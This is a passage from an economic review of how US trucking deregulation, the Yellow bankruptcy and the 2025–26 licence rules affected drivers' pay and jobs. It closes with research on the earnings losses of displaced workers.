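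A Brookings Institution study estimated that shippers got 83 percent of their benefit from deregulation through lower rates and the rest through faster service. Belzer also uses this figure to argue that 83 percent of the gain was a transfer from trucking workers to shippers. But lower rates can also come out of carriers' profits or savings from fewer empty trips. Employees probably did pay for most of the rate cut, though the 83 percent doesn't measure their share. *Shifting Gears in the Corner Office* (Burks, Guy and Maxwell, 2004) found that trucking executives' real earnings fell for a year or two after deregulation, levelled off, and recovered in the mid-1980s. Drivers' earnings, by contrast, fell steadily from 1979.

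### Trucking compared with other deregulated industries

Trucking was one of several industries that the federal government opened to competition around this time. Peoples (1998), in *Deregulation and the Labor Market*, compared what happened to workers in four of them.

| Industry | Earnings of non-management workers | Size of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking | Fell sharply | Rose dramatically |
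| Airlines | Fell somewhat | Rose dramatically |
| Telecommunications | Fell slightly | Held steady |
| Railways | Barely fell | Fell dramatically |

Workers in trucking and on the railways had nearly opposite experiences. Because entry into trucking was easy, non-union firms could hire drivers and undercut the old carriers. Hendricks and Sassalos say that essentially all the new trucking jobs were non-union. Railway workers kept their high wages, and more than 70 percent stayed in a union. But Peoples notes in the 2020 commentary that the railways cut crew sizes and needed fewer workers as technology improved.

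Lower prices can therefore lead to pay cuts or job losses, and which one seems to depend partly on how easily new firms can enter. The same may apply to occupations exposed to AI. If a tool lets newcomers do work that used to need an expensive specialist, the number of jobs could rise while the specialists' pay falls.

Evidence from bus drivers suggests that a fall in union pay after deregulation is not enough to prove that the union had been collecting rent. *Motor Bus Driver Earnings in Regulated and Deregulated Environments* (1994), which covers 1973 to 1990, found that union bus drivers' pay fell after deregulation, but non-union pay fell too, and the union premium did not shrink. In trucking, the evidence of rent is that union pay fell while non-union pay held up, at least until the mid-1980s.

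### Union carriers that survived

Company accounts give a different picture from household surveys. Belzer used the annual reports that larger general-freight carriers filed for selected years from 1977 to 1990. Average earnings per employee fell by 19.6 percent at unionised carriers and by 28.6 percent at non-union ones, and Belzer reports that the union premium rose from 14.1 to 24.3 percent. These premium figures seem to be shares of union pay. Measured the usual way, as a share of non-union pay, the dollar amounts give a premium of about 17 percent in 1977 and 31 percent in 1990.

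After Belzer also adjusted for the type of freight, length of haul, market share, profits and region, a Teamsters presence was associated with average earnings that were $2,119 a year higher in 1977 and $4,876 higher in 1990. These accounts cover all of a carrier's employees, including clerks and dockworkers. The calculation included 333 carriers in 1977 but only 99 in 1990, when many of the carriers that had struggled most were gone.

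Henrickson and Wilson (2008), in *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, also used company data and pointed out this problem. Deregulation had very little effect on average pay at the union firms that survived and a much bigger effect at non-union firms, so the union pay premium rose, but only for employees of the surviving firms. Many union firms left the industry, and union employment fell dramatically. These averages exclude drivers whose carriers closed.

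Company accounts and household surveys also measure pay differently. Company accounts can include fringe benefits, while household surveys usually compare hourly wages. Henrickson and Wilson think the inclusion of benefits explains part of the contrast, because the Teamsters negotiated fairly generous benefits after deregulation. Engel cites evidence that non-union drivers' paid hours fell more than union drivers' between 1973 and 1985, so the union premium shrank less in weekly pay than in hourly pay. Many truckload drivers also wait or load without pay, and those who report these hours in a survey will appear to earn less per hour than the carrier's mileage rate suggests.

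Engel also cites a study of company accounts by Corsi and Stowers that disagrees with Belzer. It found that between 1977 and 1987 pay per employee fell by 25 percent at less-than-truckload carriers, most of them unionised, and hardly changed at truckload carriers. These results are closer to those of the household surveys. It is unclear how much of the difference from Belzer's results comes from the choice of carriers, the years, or the way carriers reported drivers whom they leased along with their trucks.

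### Less-than-truckload and truckload drivers

Earlier researchers mostly lacked data that separated truckload from less-than-truckload carriers in the for-hire industry. Burks and Guy (2012), in *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For?*, found older company data that did. They compared average annual earnings at each carrier before and after deregulation, including only long-distance drivers paid by the mile. The union premium survived at less-than-truckload carriers, where union coverage fell slowly, but both the premium and coverage fell sharply at truckload carriers. Rose's argument implied that the premium should have shrunk throughout the regulated industry once the rents were gone.

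Belzer's figures for 1991, from 132 carriers, show how far apart the two segments were by then.

| Average pay per mile, 1991 | Union | Non-union |
|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload | 35.8¢ | 26.8¢ |
| Truckload | 28.4¢ | 23.1¢ |
| All general freight | 34.7¢ | 24.3¢ |

The union rate was 43 percent higher than the non-union rate across all carriers, 34 percent higher within less-than-truckload, and 23 percent higher within truckload. The overall gap is wider than either segment's because most union carriers were in the better-paid segment. A household survey that does not record the segment will count part of the pay difference between segments as a union premium. The truckload union average comes from only eight carriers, so little of the premium may have remained in that segment.

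Burks and Guy attributed the lasting less-than-truckload premium to work organisation, and rejected the explanations that the drivers were more able or the work less pleasant. A less-than-truckload carrier has already paid for a network of terminals. A strike leaves those terminals idle, so the carrier has good reason to share some of its earnings from them with the union. Economists call such earnings *quasi-rents*. A truckload carrier owns mostly tractors and trailers, and its customers can switch to a rival the same day.

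That accounts for the union premium within the segment. But even non-union less-than-truckload drivers earned more than non-union truckload drivers, which Burks and Guy attribute to fairness. Road drivers at less-than-truckload carriers compare their pay with that of other groups of workers at the same company, which makes it hard for the carrier to hold one group's wages down.

A displaced union driver who moved from one less-than-truckload carrier to another might therefore have lost little pay. At 1991 rates, one who moved from a unionised national less-than-truckload carrier to a non-union national truckload carrier would have gone from 40.1 to 22.7 cents a mile, a 43 percent cut.

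### A rent or pay for better drivers

The size of such losses also depends on why union drivers earned a premium. If it came only from the union's bargaining power, the extra pay was rent, and a driver loses it with the job. If union carriers used high pay to attract better drivers, a good driver who loses the job might still earn more than average elsewhere.

In the 1993 study, Hirsch tested this by comparing the same drivers' pay before and after they joined or left a union job, using pairs of surveys one year apart from 1983–84 to 1989–90. This method removes differences between drivers that stay the same over time, which a comparison of different drivers at a single date mixes with the effect of the union. The premium was far smaller by this method, and Hirsch suggested that about half of the premium found by comparing different drivers was pay for driver quality.

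With a log union premium of 0.30, a displaced union driver who moves to a non-union carrier loses about 26 percent of pay if the whole premium is rent, and about 14 percent if half of it reflects driver quality.

But Hirsch's method probably understates the premium, because few drivers change union status in any one year and survey errors look like changes. If 5 drivers in every 100 really switch and the survey wrongly records a switch for another 3, the measured premium is only five eighths of the true one, because the pay of those 3 does not change. Drivers new to a union carrier may also start below the top of the scale. "Half" is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share due to driver quality, unless union carriers also lost their best drivers first.

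Belzer accepts the evidence on driver quality but argues that high wages had attracted capable people, and that executives at truckload carriers complained of worse recruits once pay had dropped. On this view, the higher wages had been worth paying, and freight became cheap partly because carriers paid less for less capable drivers. Bearth, in *Trucking Is No Sweatshop*, a trade-press reply to Belzer's later book, describes Belzer as a former truck driver and "union sympathizer". Burks and Guy disagree with both Belzer and Hirsch on quality because they found no role for differences between drivers.

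The union pay premium can include both rent and a return to skill. A carrier that pays above the market rate because of its union gets more applicants and can hire the best of them, so part of the premium goes to skill even though the union caused all of it. A displaced driver keeps the skill, but the next employer may not pay extra for it. Payment by the mile rewards mileage more than careful handling of freight, so a good truckload driver may earn little more than an average one.

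### The end of state regulation

Most states kept regulating freight within their borders after 1980. *Union Wage Premiums Following Intrastate Deregulation* (Trick and Peoples, 2010) reports, from earlier work, that freight within Texas cost 40 percent more to move than comparable interstate freight. Carriers in states that regulated this freight could still earn rents and share them with union drivers, so the premiums that Rose and Hirsch measured in the 1980s may have included some of those rents.

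Trick and Peoples used household surveys from 1983 to 2006 to compare union pay premiums in states with strict, partial and no trucking regulation. In strictly regulated states, the premium for for-hire drivers varied between 33 and 45 percent before 1995, with no clear trend. After federal law ended state control in 1995, it fell from 41 percent that year to 28 percent in 2004. In partly regulated states it fell similarly, from 45 percent to 27 percent by 2005. Premiums at private fleets in the same states stayed roughly flat, and the for-hire premium rose in states that had never regulated trucking or had already stopped. A national decline in union power would not easily explain these differences between fleets and states.

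The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop in 1995, and the samples were small, with between 288 and 652 for-hire drivers a year nationwide. Union for-hire drivers remained more likely than non-union ones to have an employer pension, by 41 percentage points before 1995 and 44 points after, so the pressure on wages did not extend to pension coverage.

Liu (2021), in the working paper *The effect of Intrastate Trucking Industry Deregulation*, compared the change in for-hire drivers' pay in the six states that deregulated early (Florida, Arizona, Maine, Wisconsin, Alaska and Vermont) with the change for other workers over the same years. For-hire drivers' pay there fell 6.1 percent relative to for-hire drivers elsewhere, 4.7 percent relative to private-fleet drivers in the same states, and 9.3 percent relative to other blue-collar workers in those states. A combined comparison gives the main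 estimate, a fall of 7.6 percent. The drop became clear only in the third year and later faded. It was largest, at 12 to 15 percent, for drivers near the middle of the pay range.

Private-fleet drivers in those states also lost 4.75 percent in pay relative to private-fleet drivers elsewhere. Liu attributes this to for-hire drivers moving to private fleets and pushing down wages there. Rose had found no such spillover from the 1980 Act. Driving jobs in the six states may instead have been doing worse for some other reason, in which case deregulation caused less of the for-hire decline than the headline estimate suggests.

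Liu's sample from before deregulation is also small, with only 198 for-hire drivers from the six states. The data start in 1979, a year before Florida deregulated. Liu acknowledges that the survey does not distinguish drivers who stay within one state from those who cross state lines, and that several of the comparison states loosened their own rules in the 1980s. Given the other studies, a wage fall of 5 to 10 percent is plausible, but this evidence alone does not establish it.

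Liu makes a much bigger claim about jobs, that about two thirds of for-hire drivers lost their jobs or changed occupation. The abstract gives 66.5 percent for drivers and 69 percent for companies that closed, but the results table shows a 69 percent fall in drivers and a 66.5 percent fall in companies. The mix-up is minor, but the claim has more serious problems.

The figures come from company records held by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Liu counted the companies and their drivers in each state and year, and estimated how far the counts fell in deregulated states compared with the others. The method compares state totals and does not follow individual drivers. An estimated loss can therefore reflect drivers retiring without being replaced, a carrier moving its registration to another state, or faster growth in other states. Liu also removed every company with a single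 truck to exclude owner-operators, so a driver who left a company job, bought a truck and kept hauling freight would count as lost.

The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 47 percent to one of about 82 percent. Liu does not say which years the company records cover. With only six deregulated states, one unusual state could change the result substantially. Nationally, trucking lost 183,000 jobs between 1979 and 1983, about 13 percent of the industry's total. A collapse five times as deep in Florida and five other states should have been obvious at the time, and the other studies of drivers' pay do not mention one.

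Deregulation in the remaining states in 1995 also makes the claim about company closures hard to believe. Trick and Peoples cite an earlier count by Peoples that found 9,826 more trucking establishments competing over the next six years.

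## Layoff counts and closures among truckers

Pay surveys do not show what happened to the drivers who lost their jobs. The little evidence on those drivers consists of a union's tally of layoffs, some unemployment rates, counts of jobs at carriers, and interviews with a few drivers after a big closure.

### The dispute over 100,000 lost jobs

In June 1981, a year after the Motor Carrier Act, the Teamsters told a Senate committee that almost 100,000 of their members had lost their jobs. The union accepted that the recession had played a part but blamed deregulation for most of the losses. It asked Congress to give displaced members priority when carriers hired again. Congress had left worker protection out of the Act, but a House committee had promised to consider new legislation if the law caused substantial hardship, so the number of job losses could affect whether the committee acted.

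Senator Dennis DeConcini asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, to look into the claim. In *Effects Of Regulatory Reform On Unemployment In The Trucking Industry* (1982), GAO concluded that a poor economy had probably caused the high unemployment and that the union's figure was unreliable.

There were good reasons to distrust the union's layoff figure. Union officials picked 37 of about 350 local branches, choosing ones they expected to cooperate, and asked how many members were on layoff in April 1981. The covering letter told the branches that the union needed to show Congress the industry's "economic hardship", and nobody checked the replies. The officials scaled the results up to the whole union, including drivers of car transporters, tankers and cement trucks, whom the survey did not cover. A member on layoff might have been off work for a day or for three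 years, and might already have been driving for someone else. The officials agreed that the survey did not measure unemployment, but said that finding out what laid-off members were doing would be extremely difficult.

The union also gave the committee a list of 416 regulated carriers that it said had employed its members and closed since August 1980. The Interstate Commerce Commission checked the list and found that at most 59 fit that description. The list included 66 duplicates, 36 firms that had closed earlier, and 21 that were still running, some with non-union staff.

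GAO's own case rests on unemployment rates in trucking and in the two industries that supply much of its freight.

| Average unemployment rate | Six quarters before the Act | Six quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking services | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Construction | 11.3% | 15.7% |

Trucking's rate rose by about a third, more than in manufacturing and slightly less than in construction. Much of the rise came before the Act became law on July 1, 1980. Unemployment in trucking rose from 5.9 percent at the end of 1979 to 9.0 percent in the second quarter of 1980. Trucking jobs also fell by about as much as freight, as they had in the previous recession. From 1974 to 1975, freight fell by 8.3 percent and jobs by 8.1 percent. From 1979 to 1980, freight fell by 7.9 percent and jobs by 7.7 percent.

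GAO then used a regression to estimate how closely trucking unemployment in each quarter moved with unemployment in manufacturing and construction, inflation, and changes in factory output. These four variables explained 81 percent of the variation in trucking unemployment. Adding a variable for the period after the Act raised that to 83 percent, and GAO took the small gain as a sign that deregulation had no significant effect.

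This is a weak argument. The extra variable changes only once, for the last six quarters of a series that starts in 1972, so it could not improve the overall fit by much even if deregulation had a large effect in those quarters. The size of the estimated effect and its margin of error would be a better test, but GAO published neither. Its quarterly predictions allow a rough estimate. For the six quarters after the Act, the equation without the reform variable predicts average unemployment of 8.8 percent, while the actual average was 9.3 percent. The economic variables therefore leave about half a point, or a fifth of the increase, unexplained. In an industry with 1.15 million employees, half a point is about 6,000 people. The true effect could be larger, because the economic variables may have picked up some of the effect of a law passed during a recession.

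The comparison also starts too late, because the Commission was already letting in new competitors before the Act. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it doesn't measure pay cuts. In 1981 the average wage under the Teamsters' national freight contract was $12.74 an hour, while non-union employees in private fleets averaged $8.60. A driver who moved from the first kind of job to the second at those wages would have lost about a third of their pay and still been counted as employed.

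The best evidence for the union's side is the fall in membership under that contract, from 283,366 in 1976 to 277,017 in 1979 and 242,909 in 1982. The drop of 34,108 in the last three years was bigger than the drop in the previous nine, but only a third of what the union claimed. Members on layoff may have stayed on the rolls, so the drop could understate layoffs, but it also includes retirees who were not replaced. GAO accepted that new competition had sped up the union's decline.

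The American Trucking Association made the only count of jobs lost at closed carriers. It confirmed that 47 companies with revenues above $1 million had closed since June 1980. The 35 for which it had employment data had lost 17,510 jobs, an average of 500 each. There was no comparable count from before the Act. In a separate sample of more than 300 large carriers, 8 failed in 1979, 15 in 1980 and 7 in 1981.

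The recession probably caused most of the rise in unemployment, while competition from non-union carriers kept many union jobs from returning. But neither the union nor the auditors traced any laid-off drivers, so we don't know how many of those on layoff in April 1981 went back to their old carrier, joined a non-union one, or left trucking.

### Tenure and turnover

No published series seems to track truck drivers' job tenure from before 1980 to after it, so we can't tell directly whether deregulation shortened it. The best substitute is turnover, which the American Trucking Associations has surveyed since the 1990s. Between 1995 and 2017, annual turnover averaged 94 percent at large truckload carriers and 79 percent at small ones. At less-than-truckload carriers it averaged 11.7 percent between 2000 and 2017. Even in early 2010, when the recession had left drivers few other jobs, more than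 a third of truckload drivers were leaving each year.

If every driver were equally likely to leave, the average job would last one year divided by the turnover rate, or about 13 months at a large truckload carrier and eight and a half years at a less-than-truckload carrier. But truckload fleets have a core of long-serving drivers and a stream of recruits who quit within months, so few drivers stay for close to 13 months. Deregulation moved a lot of freight and jobs to truckload carriers, so drivers' average tenure probably fell, but this is an inference from where the jobs went.

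High turnover makes it easier for a displaced driver to find work, because truckload carriers are always hiring. But most of their openings are jobs that other drivers keep leaving. So a driver who loses a job at a less-than-truckload carrier may be driving again within weeks and still be much worse off.

Carriers also grow, shrink and close at a high rate. *Job Creation and Job Destruction Dynamics in the U.S. Truck Transportation Industry* (Miller, Phares and Burks, 2023) used census records of every trucking firm with employees and found that about 27 percent of the industry's jobs moved between carriers each year from 1995 to 2019. The rate of job loss falls quickly as carriers get older, entirely because older carriers are less likely to close. When Central Freight Lines, a large less-than-truckload carrier, announced its closure in 2021, rivals including Saia and XPO moved quickly to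 take on its terminals, equipment and workers. But the census records only count jobs, so they don't show whether drivers moved to the new carriers along with the jobs, or at what pay.

### Employees who became owner-operators

Some drivers who lose a company job buy or lease a truck, so they never show up as unemployed. Researchers disagree about how many drivers did this after deregulation. GAO found that deregulation had no significant effect on self-employment. The number of self-employed truckers rose steadily from 155,000 in 1976 to 200,000 in 1981, and their share of the trucking workforce averaged 13.7 percent before the Act and 14.8 percent after it. An equation without a reform variable explained 91 percent of the changes in this share, and one with it explained 88 percent. Adding a variable should not make an equation fit the same data noticeably worse, so the two equations must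 have differed in some other way, and comparing them is not much use.

The same GAO report includes contrary evidence from truck-stop surveys. The share of drivers at general freight carriers who were owner-operators rose from 2 percent in 1978 to 14 percent in 1980. Most of the Teamsters' freight members worked at these carriers.

Peoples and Peteraf (1995), in *Deregulation and the Competitive Fringe*, found a much larger effect. They used household surveys of 5,537 for-hire drivers between 1973 and 1988 to model each driver's choice between a company job and self-employment. The model controls for age, schooling, race, region, fuel prices, unemployment, union strength and the earnings gap between the two kinds of work. With these factors held at their later levels, the chance that a driver was an owner-operator rose from 21.2 percent before 1979 to 46.7 percent afterwards. Deregulation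 also weakened the union and narrowed the earnings gap, and with these indirect effects included, the chance rose by 155.6 percent.

The two studies measured different things. GAO had only six quarters of data after the Act, while Peoples and Peteraf had data up to 1988. GAO's 14.8 percent share for self-employed truckers also seems to include clerks and dockworkers in the total, since 200,000 self-employed truckers added to 1.15 million employees gives almost exactly that figure. Counting only drivers gives a higher share.

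Even so, the larger estimate is probably too high. The six surveys before 1979 include 1,916 company drivers, or about 319 each, and the nine surveys after it include 1,632, or about 181 each. Trucking employment grew over most of this period, so the number of company drivers in the country cannot have dropped by over 40 percent. A change in how the surveys sampled employees might explain the drop in the sample, and would make self-employment seem to have grown faster than it did. The variable for deregulation also picks up anything else that changed around 1979.

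Peoples and Peteraf describe the move to owner-operation as a choice, and think the new rules made it more attractive by letting owner-operators haul freight under their own authority. But some drivers may have had little choice. In the same model, a 10 percent rise in the unemployment rate, say from 6 to 6.6 percent, goes with a 7.9 percent rise in the chance of being an owner-operator. Peoples and Peteraf take this to mean that drivers turn to self-employment when other work is scarce, and note that some may have worked only on and off.

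Owner-operators after deregulation also earned less than company drivers had before it. They averaged $22,615 a year in 1985 dollars, 17 percent less than the company drivers' $27,222. The surveys interviewed different people each year, so they do not show how many owner-operators had once held company jobs or what they had earned in those jobs.

### Moves out of driving

The household survey interviews people twice, a year apart, so it also records who has changed occupation. Among men employed as drivers by for-hire carriers between 2003 and 2017, about 82 percent were still in that work a year later, compared with about 71 percent of drivers in private fleets. Truckers often change employers, but they were less likely to change occupation than men in most other occupations, after adjusting for factors such as age, education and pay.

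Those who did leave driving mostly went to work that needs similar schooling, as the table of their new occupations shows.

| New occupation | Left for-hire driving | Left private-fleet driving |
|---|---|---|
| Other transport and material moving | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Management | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Service | 10.9% | 9.9% |
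| Production | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Sales | 6.5% | 12.0% |

More than half of the men who left for-hire driving stayed in transport and warehousing, often as freight handlers, dispatchers, supervisors or mechanics. Some of the moves into management were probably promotions. Drivers with higher weekly earnings were less likely to leave, as one would expect if most departures were voluntary.

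The main weakness of these figures for studying displaced drivers is that they mix people who quit for a better job with people who lost one. The analysis of who leaves driving also covers only men who had a job at both interviews, so it omits drivers who were still out of work a year after a layoff. The figures can therefore hide large job losses, as they did around the recession of 2007 to 2009. Payroll jobs for heavy truck drivers fell by about 13 percent between 2007 and 2010, yet the share of for-hire drivers still driving a year later stayed between 80 and 83 percent throughout. A clerk who enters the wrong occupation code can also make it look as if someone changed occupation.

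### The closure of Yellow

Yellow, the third-largest less-than-truckload carrier in the country, stopped operating at the end of July 2023 and filed for bankruptcy a week later, the largest bankruptcy in American trucking history. The usual count is 30,000 jobs lost, 22,000 of them held by Teamsters. Law360's *8 Lessons Yellow Corp. Layoffs Can Teach Distressed Cos* says about 25,500 workers were dismissed without proper notice, which matches the 22,000 union members plus about 3,500 non-union staff. Dockworkers, dispatchers and other staff lost their jobs along with drivers, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner. Yellow had about 6,000 drivers on runs between terminals.

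Yellow still blames its closure on the Teamsters' strike threat, while the union blames management and points to the billions of dollars in concessions its members had made since 2009. Yellow had nearly $1.5 billion of long-term debt by the end of 2022 and wanted to merge its four networks, which required changes to drivers' jobs that the Teamsters would not accept. After Yellow missed a payment to the union's pension and health funds, the union gave notice of a strike. Customers left within days, and daily shipments fell from about 40,000 to almost none, according to FreightWaves' *Why Teamsters allowed 22,000 union jobs to vanish*. Whatever the cause, rivals needed drivers to haul Yellow's freight, which should have helped Yellow's former workers find new jobs.

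Some former Yellow drivers still struggled to find work. Tracy Cullen, who had driven for Yellow for nearly 40 years, had to look for a job again and expected union jobs to be scarce in Tennessee, according to Marketplace's *Former Yellow drivers have trouble finding jobs in right-to-work Tennessee*. Chris Dowdy sent out dozens of applications and was out of work for a month, while his wife took a second job. He said two companies had told him they would have hired him if he had not worked for Yellow, and he thought employers did not want former union members. He eventually found a union job driving for the grocery chain Kroger. Several of Yellow's competitors told WPLN, the Nashville radio station that first reported the story, that they were hiring, and Saia invited former Yellow drivers to apply.

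Manuel Gomez, a driver in Albuquerque, had earned about $92,000 a year at Yellow. Three months after the closure he was living on unemployment benefits, and the only offers close to his old pay were for contract work in which he would rent the truck from the company and carry the liability himself (Ivanova 2023, *The largest freight bankruptcy in history punched a $5 billion hole*). Reporters tend to look for people who are struggling, and they spoke to these drivers within a few months of the closure. Their accounts therefore show what can happen to a displaced driver, but not how common refusals were or what the drivers earned later.

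Industry totals suggest that rivals did not quickly make up for the jobs lost at Yellow. Trucking employment fell by 31,000 over three months in the autumn of 2023, about as many jobs as Yellow had, according to Land Line's *Trucking jobs fall to lowest point since 2021, more losses ahead likely* (2025). The total would have fallen much less if other carriers had hired most of Yellow's workers without cutting jobs elsewhere. But freight was weak that year and other carriers were also cutting jobs, and some Yellow workers may have replaced drivers who had retired or quit, so we cannot tell from the total how many returned to trucking.

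The drivers also lost seniority, which at a union carrier decides who gets the better runs and schedules. Few could expect another union job in the same segment. ABF and TForce, the two large national carriers that still had union contracts, together employed 16,400 Teamsters. If both had added a tenth more Teamsters, they would have had room for only about 7 percent of Yellow's union members. Some former employees had already put off retirement because of Yellow's underfunded pensions, and estimated they would get $1,000 a month less than planned.

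Yellow's former workers also spent three years trying to recover money the company owed them. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff, and makes those that don't liable for back pay and benefits. Yellow sent notices only as it was closing, and a judge found in December 2024 that they did not explain the closure properly.

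In February 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware (2025) ruled against the union members anyway. The judge held that Yellow was no longer an "employer" under the WARN Act when it ordered their dismissal on 30 July 2023, because by then it was only winding up its affairs. The roughly 3,500 non-union staff did have a valid claim because they had lost their jobs two days earlier, when Yellow was still making deliveries, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters’ WARN claims against Yellow fall short in federal bankruptcy court*. The judge added that if the ruling about union members was wrong, they should get 14 days' pay rather than 60. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the decision in June 2026.

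The union and the trustee selling off Yellow's assets then reached a settlement in principle on 1 October 2026. Murphy (2026) sets out the terms in *IBT MEMO*, the union's notice to its branches.

| Claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unused paid time off | $65.8 million |
| Sick leave | $5.7 million |
| Missing notice under federal law (5 days' damages) | About $15 million |
| Missing notice under New Jersey law (30 days' damages) | $2.19 million |
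| Unused personal holidays | $1.75 million |
| Grievances pending at the closure | $1.2 million |

The settlement totals about $92 million, an average of around $4,200 for each of the 22,000 Teamsters. Most of it is pay for leave they had already earned. The payment for missing notice under federal law comes to less than $700 each. Murphy expected most members to receive their claims in full up to a cap of $22,650, and less than 20 cents on the dollar for any amount above it. The court still had to approve the settlement, and payments would follow some months later.

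No study seems to have tracked the pay or jobs of former workers at Yellow or at Consolidated Freightways, another unionised less-than-truckload carrier, which closed in 2002. The closest evidence is on bankruptcies in general. Researchers at the Chicago Fed followed about 234,000 people who had worked for 130 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1992 and 2005. Their earnings fell by 13 percent on average in the year of the filing. Over the next six years they lost a total of 87 percent of a year's pay compared with similar workers at similar companies, even after counting unemployment benefits. For a driver on $92,000, that would be about $80,000, or three and a half times the cap on claims against Yellow. Yellow's drivers could have done better because their skills were in demand at other carriers, or worse because many companies in the sample may have survived bankruptcy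 and Yellow did not.

### The licence rules of 2025 and 2026

Unlike carrier closures, which remove jobs but leave drivers free to work elsewhere, the federal government's recent rules on English and on licences for foreign nationals stop drivers from working while their jobs remain. In May 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, revived a penalty that lets inspectors put drivers "out of service", meaning they have to stop driving, if their English fails to meet the federal standard. Duffy said on 10 December that 9,500 drivers had received this penalty. The count does not show how many later passed and went back to work, or how many left trucking.

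The change to the licences affects far more drivers. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation issued an interim rule restricting these non-domiciled licences, and expected it to remove almost 200,000 of them. A lawsuit had put that rule on hold by December, but a final rule took effect in March 2026. If everyone who no longer qualifies had been driving heavy trucks full-time, they would make up about 9 percent of the occupation. The real share is probably lower, since some people hold a licence without using it.

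The effect of the rules is hard to see in the job figures. Trucking lost nearly 14,000 jobs in the three months to November 2025, leaving about 1.51 million, the fewest since June 2021. Land Line calls the correlation with the new policies strong, but says it is unclear how many of the losses the policies caused. The industry had already lost more than 53,000 jobs in 2023 and nearly 18,000 in 2024, before any of these rules. If many of the affected drivers were owner-operators, whom the payroll figures leave out, the fall in jobs would understate how many stopped driving.

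Freight prices are better evidence that drivers were leaving. At the end of 2025, the price of hauling single loads was high for the season even though demand was fairly weak, as one would expect if fewer trucks were available. Fong (2026) reports in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that by September 2026 trucking had a labour shortage, drivers' wages had risen, and carriers were turning down many of the loads shippers offered. Fong attributes the high prices mainly to the loss of carriers rather than rising demand.

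So the drivers who stayed probably gained, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of their raise came from the rules. The gain may not last, because higher pay attracts recruits, who can qualify in a few months. Carriers can also respond to higher pay by buying driverless trucks, which Fong thinks the shortage is already making more attractive.

Almost nothing is known about the drivers the rules excluded, because layoff counts mostly miss people who lose a licence. There are no published data yet on whether these drivers found other work, or at what pay.

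## Payroll records of earnings after job loss, and the effect of age

Economists have followed many thousands of displaced workers, but nobody followed the drivers who lost their jobs after 1980 or at Yellow. American employers report each worker's pay to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and researchers can link these reports into work histories that cover years before and after a layoff. The histories usually omit occupation, so researchers cannot pick out truck drivers.

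### The mass-layoff method

Payroll records don't show why someone left a job. A person who disappears from an employer's records may have lost the job, found a better one or retired. Researchers therefore study employers that cut their workforce by 30 percent or more within about a year. They count workers as displaced if they left around that time after at least three years with the employer, or six in the stricter studies. A few of these workers may have quit, but most departures during such a large cut are probably the employer's decision. The comparison group is workers with similar tenure who kept their jobs.

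The standard calculation fits an equation to everyone's quarterly earnings:

earnings = a + g + bX + L(k) + error

Here a is the worker's usual pay, g is the effect of that quarter on everyone's pay, and X covers age and sex. L(k) applies only to displaced workers and gives their average earnings loss k quarters after they left, or before they left if k is negative. Because a allows for each worker's usual pay, the two groups need not have earned the same before the layoff.

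The estimated earnings loss depends on who is in each group. If the comparison workers must keep the same job for the whole period, they do better than the average person who escaped the layoff, and the loss looks too big. Many studies also drop displaced workers who go a full calendar year without pay, which makes the loss look too small. Anyone who moves to another state or becomes self-employed no longer appears in a single state's records.

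### Average losses

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) set the pattern for this research in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. They studied Pennsylvania workers with at least six years' tenure who left shrinking firms in the early 1980s, and found long-term earnings losses averaging 25 percent a year. Earnings began to fall before workers left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms. Losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local job market and the worker's former industry. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledged that their records did not distinguish layoffs from quits or dismissals for poor work, so they counted some workers as displaced who were not.

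The remedy for losing a quarter of one's pay for years depends on the cause. If people earn less because they work fewer hours, finding them full-time work would solve the problem. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) separates hours from hourly pay, using data from Washington State, where employers report both. It compares 2,690 workers displaced between 2008 and 2010 with 13,290 who kept their jobs. All had at least six years' tenure, and the displaced workers were aged 20 to 50.

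Five years after the layoff, the displaced workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group. In the first year nearly all of the loss came from lost hours, but by the fifth year about 70 percent came from lower hourly pay. Lachowska and colleagues divided the fall in hourly pay into three parts. An *employer premium* is what a firm pays all its workers above the going rate. A *match effect* is the extra a particular worker earns at a particular firm, for example because their skills suit it unusually well. The remainder is the direct effect of displacement, including lost seniority and any stigma. Applying their shares to the 16 percent loss gives a rough breakdown.

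| Source of the loss after five years | Share of the fall in hourly pay | Approximate part of the 16 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hours | – | 5 points |
| Lost match with the old employer | 57% | 6 points |
| Direct effect of displacement | 26% | 3 points |
| Lost employer premium | 17% | 2 points |

The employer premium accounts for even less, about 9 percent, when Lachowska and colleagues measure it against total earnings. In Washington, 70 percent of displaced workers moved to firms with the same or a higher premium, and they still took a substantial pay cut. Most economists had expected the premium to matter more, since workers tend to move to better-paying firms over a career and a layoff should push them back to lower-paying ones. The match effect is harder to interpret because it includes both the value of skills that fit one employer and lasting company pay rules that give a worker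 more than they could get elsewhere.

### The spread behind the averages

An average loss of 16 or 25 percent could mean that everyone loses about that much, or that a few people lose nearly everything. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate loss for each of 15,500 workers whose firms closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. For each worker, they picked 20 people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation who had kept their jobs and whose pay over the previous five years was most similar. They weighted these 20 so that their combined earnings tracked the displaced worker's up to the closure, and counted the later gap as the loss.

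Over the five years after job loss, workers lost an average of 1.26 years' worth of their old pay. The average was high because a minority lost almost all of their pay. The most common loss was 0.28 years' worth, or about three months' pay, and 3,631 people (23 percent) earned more than their comparison group.

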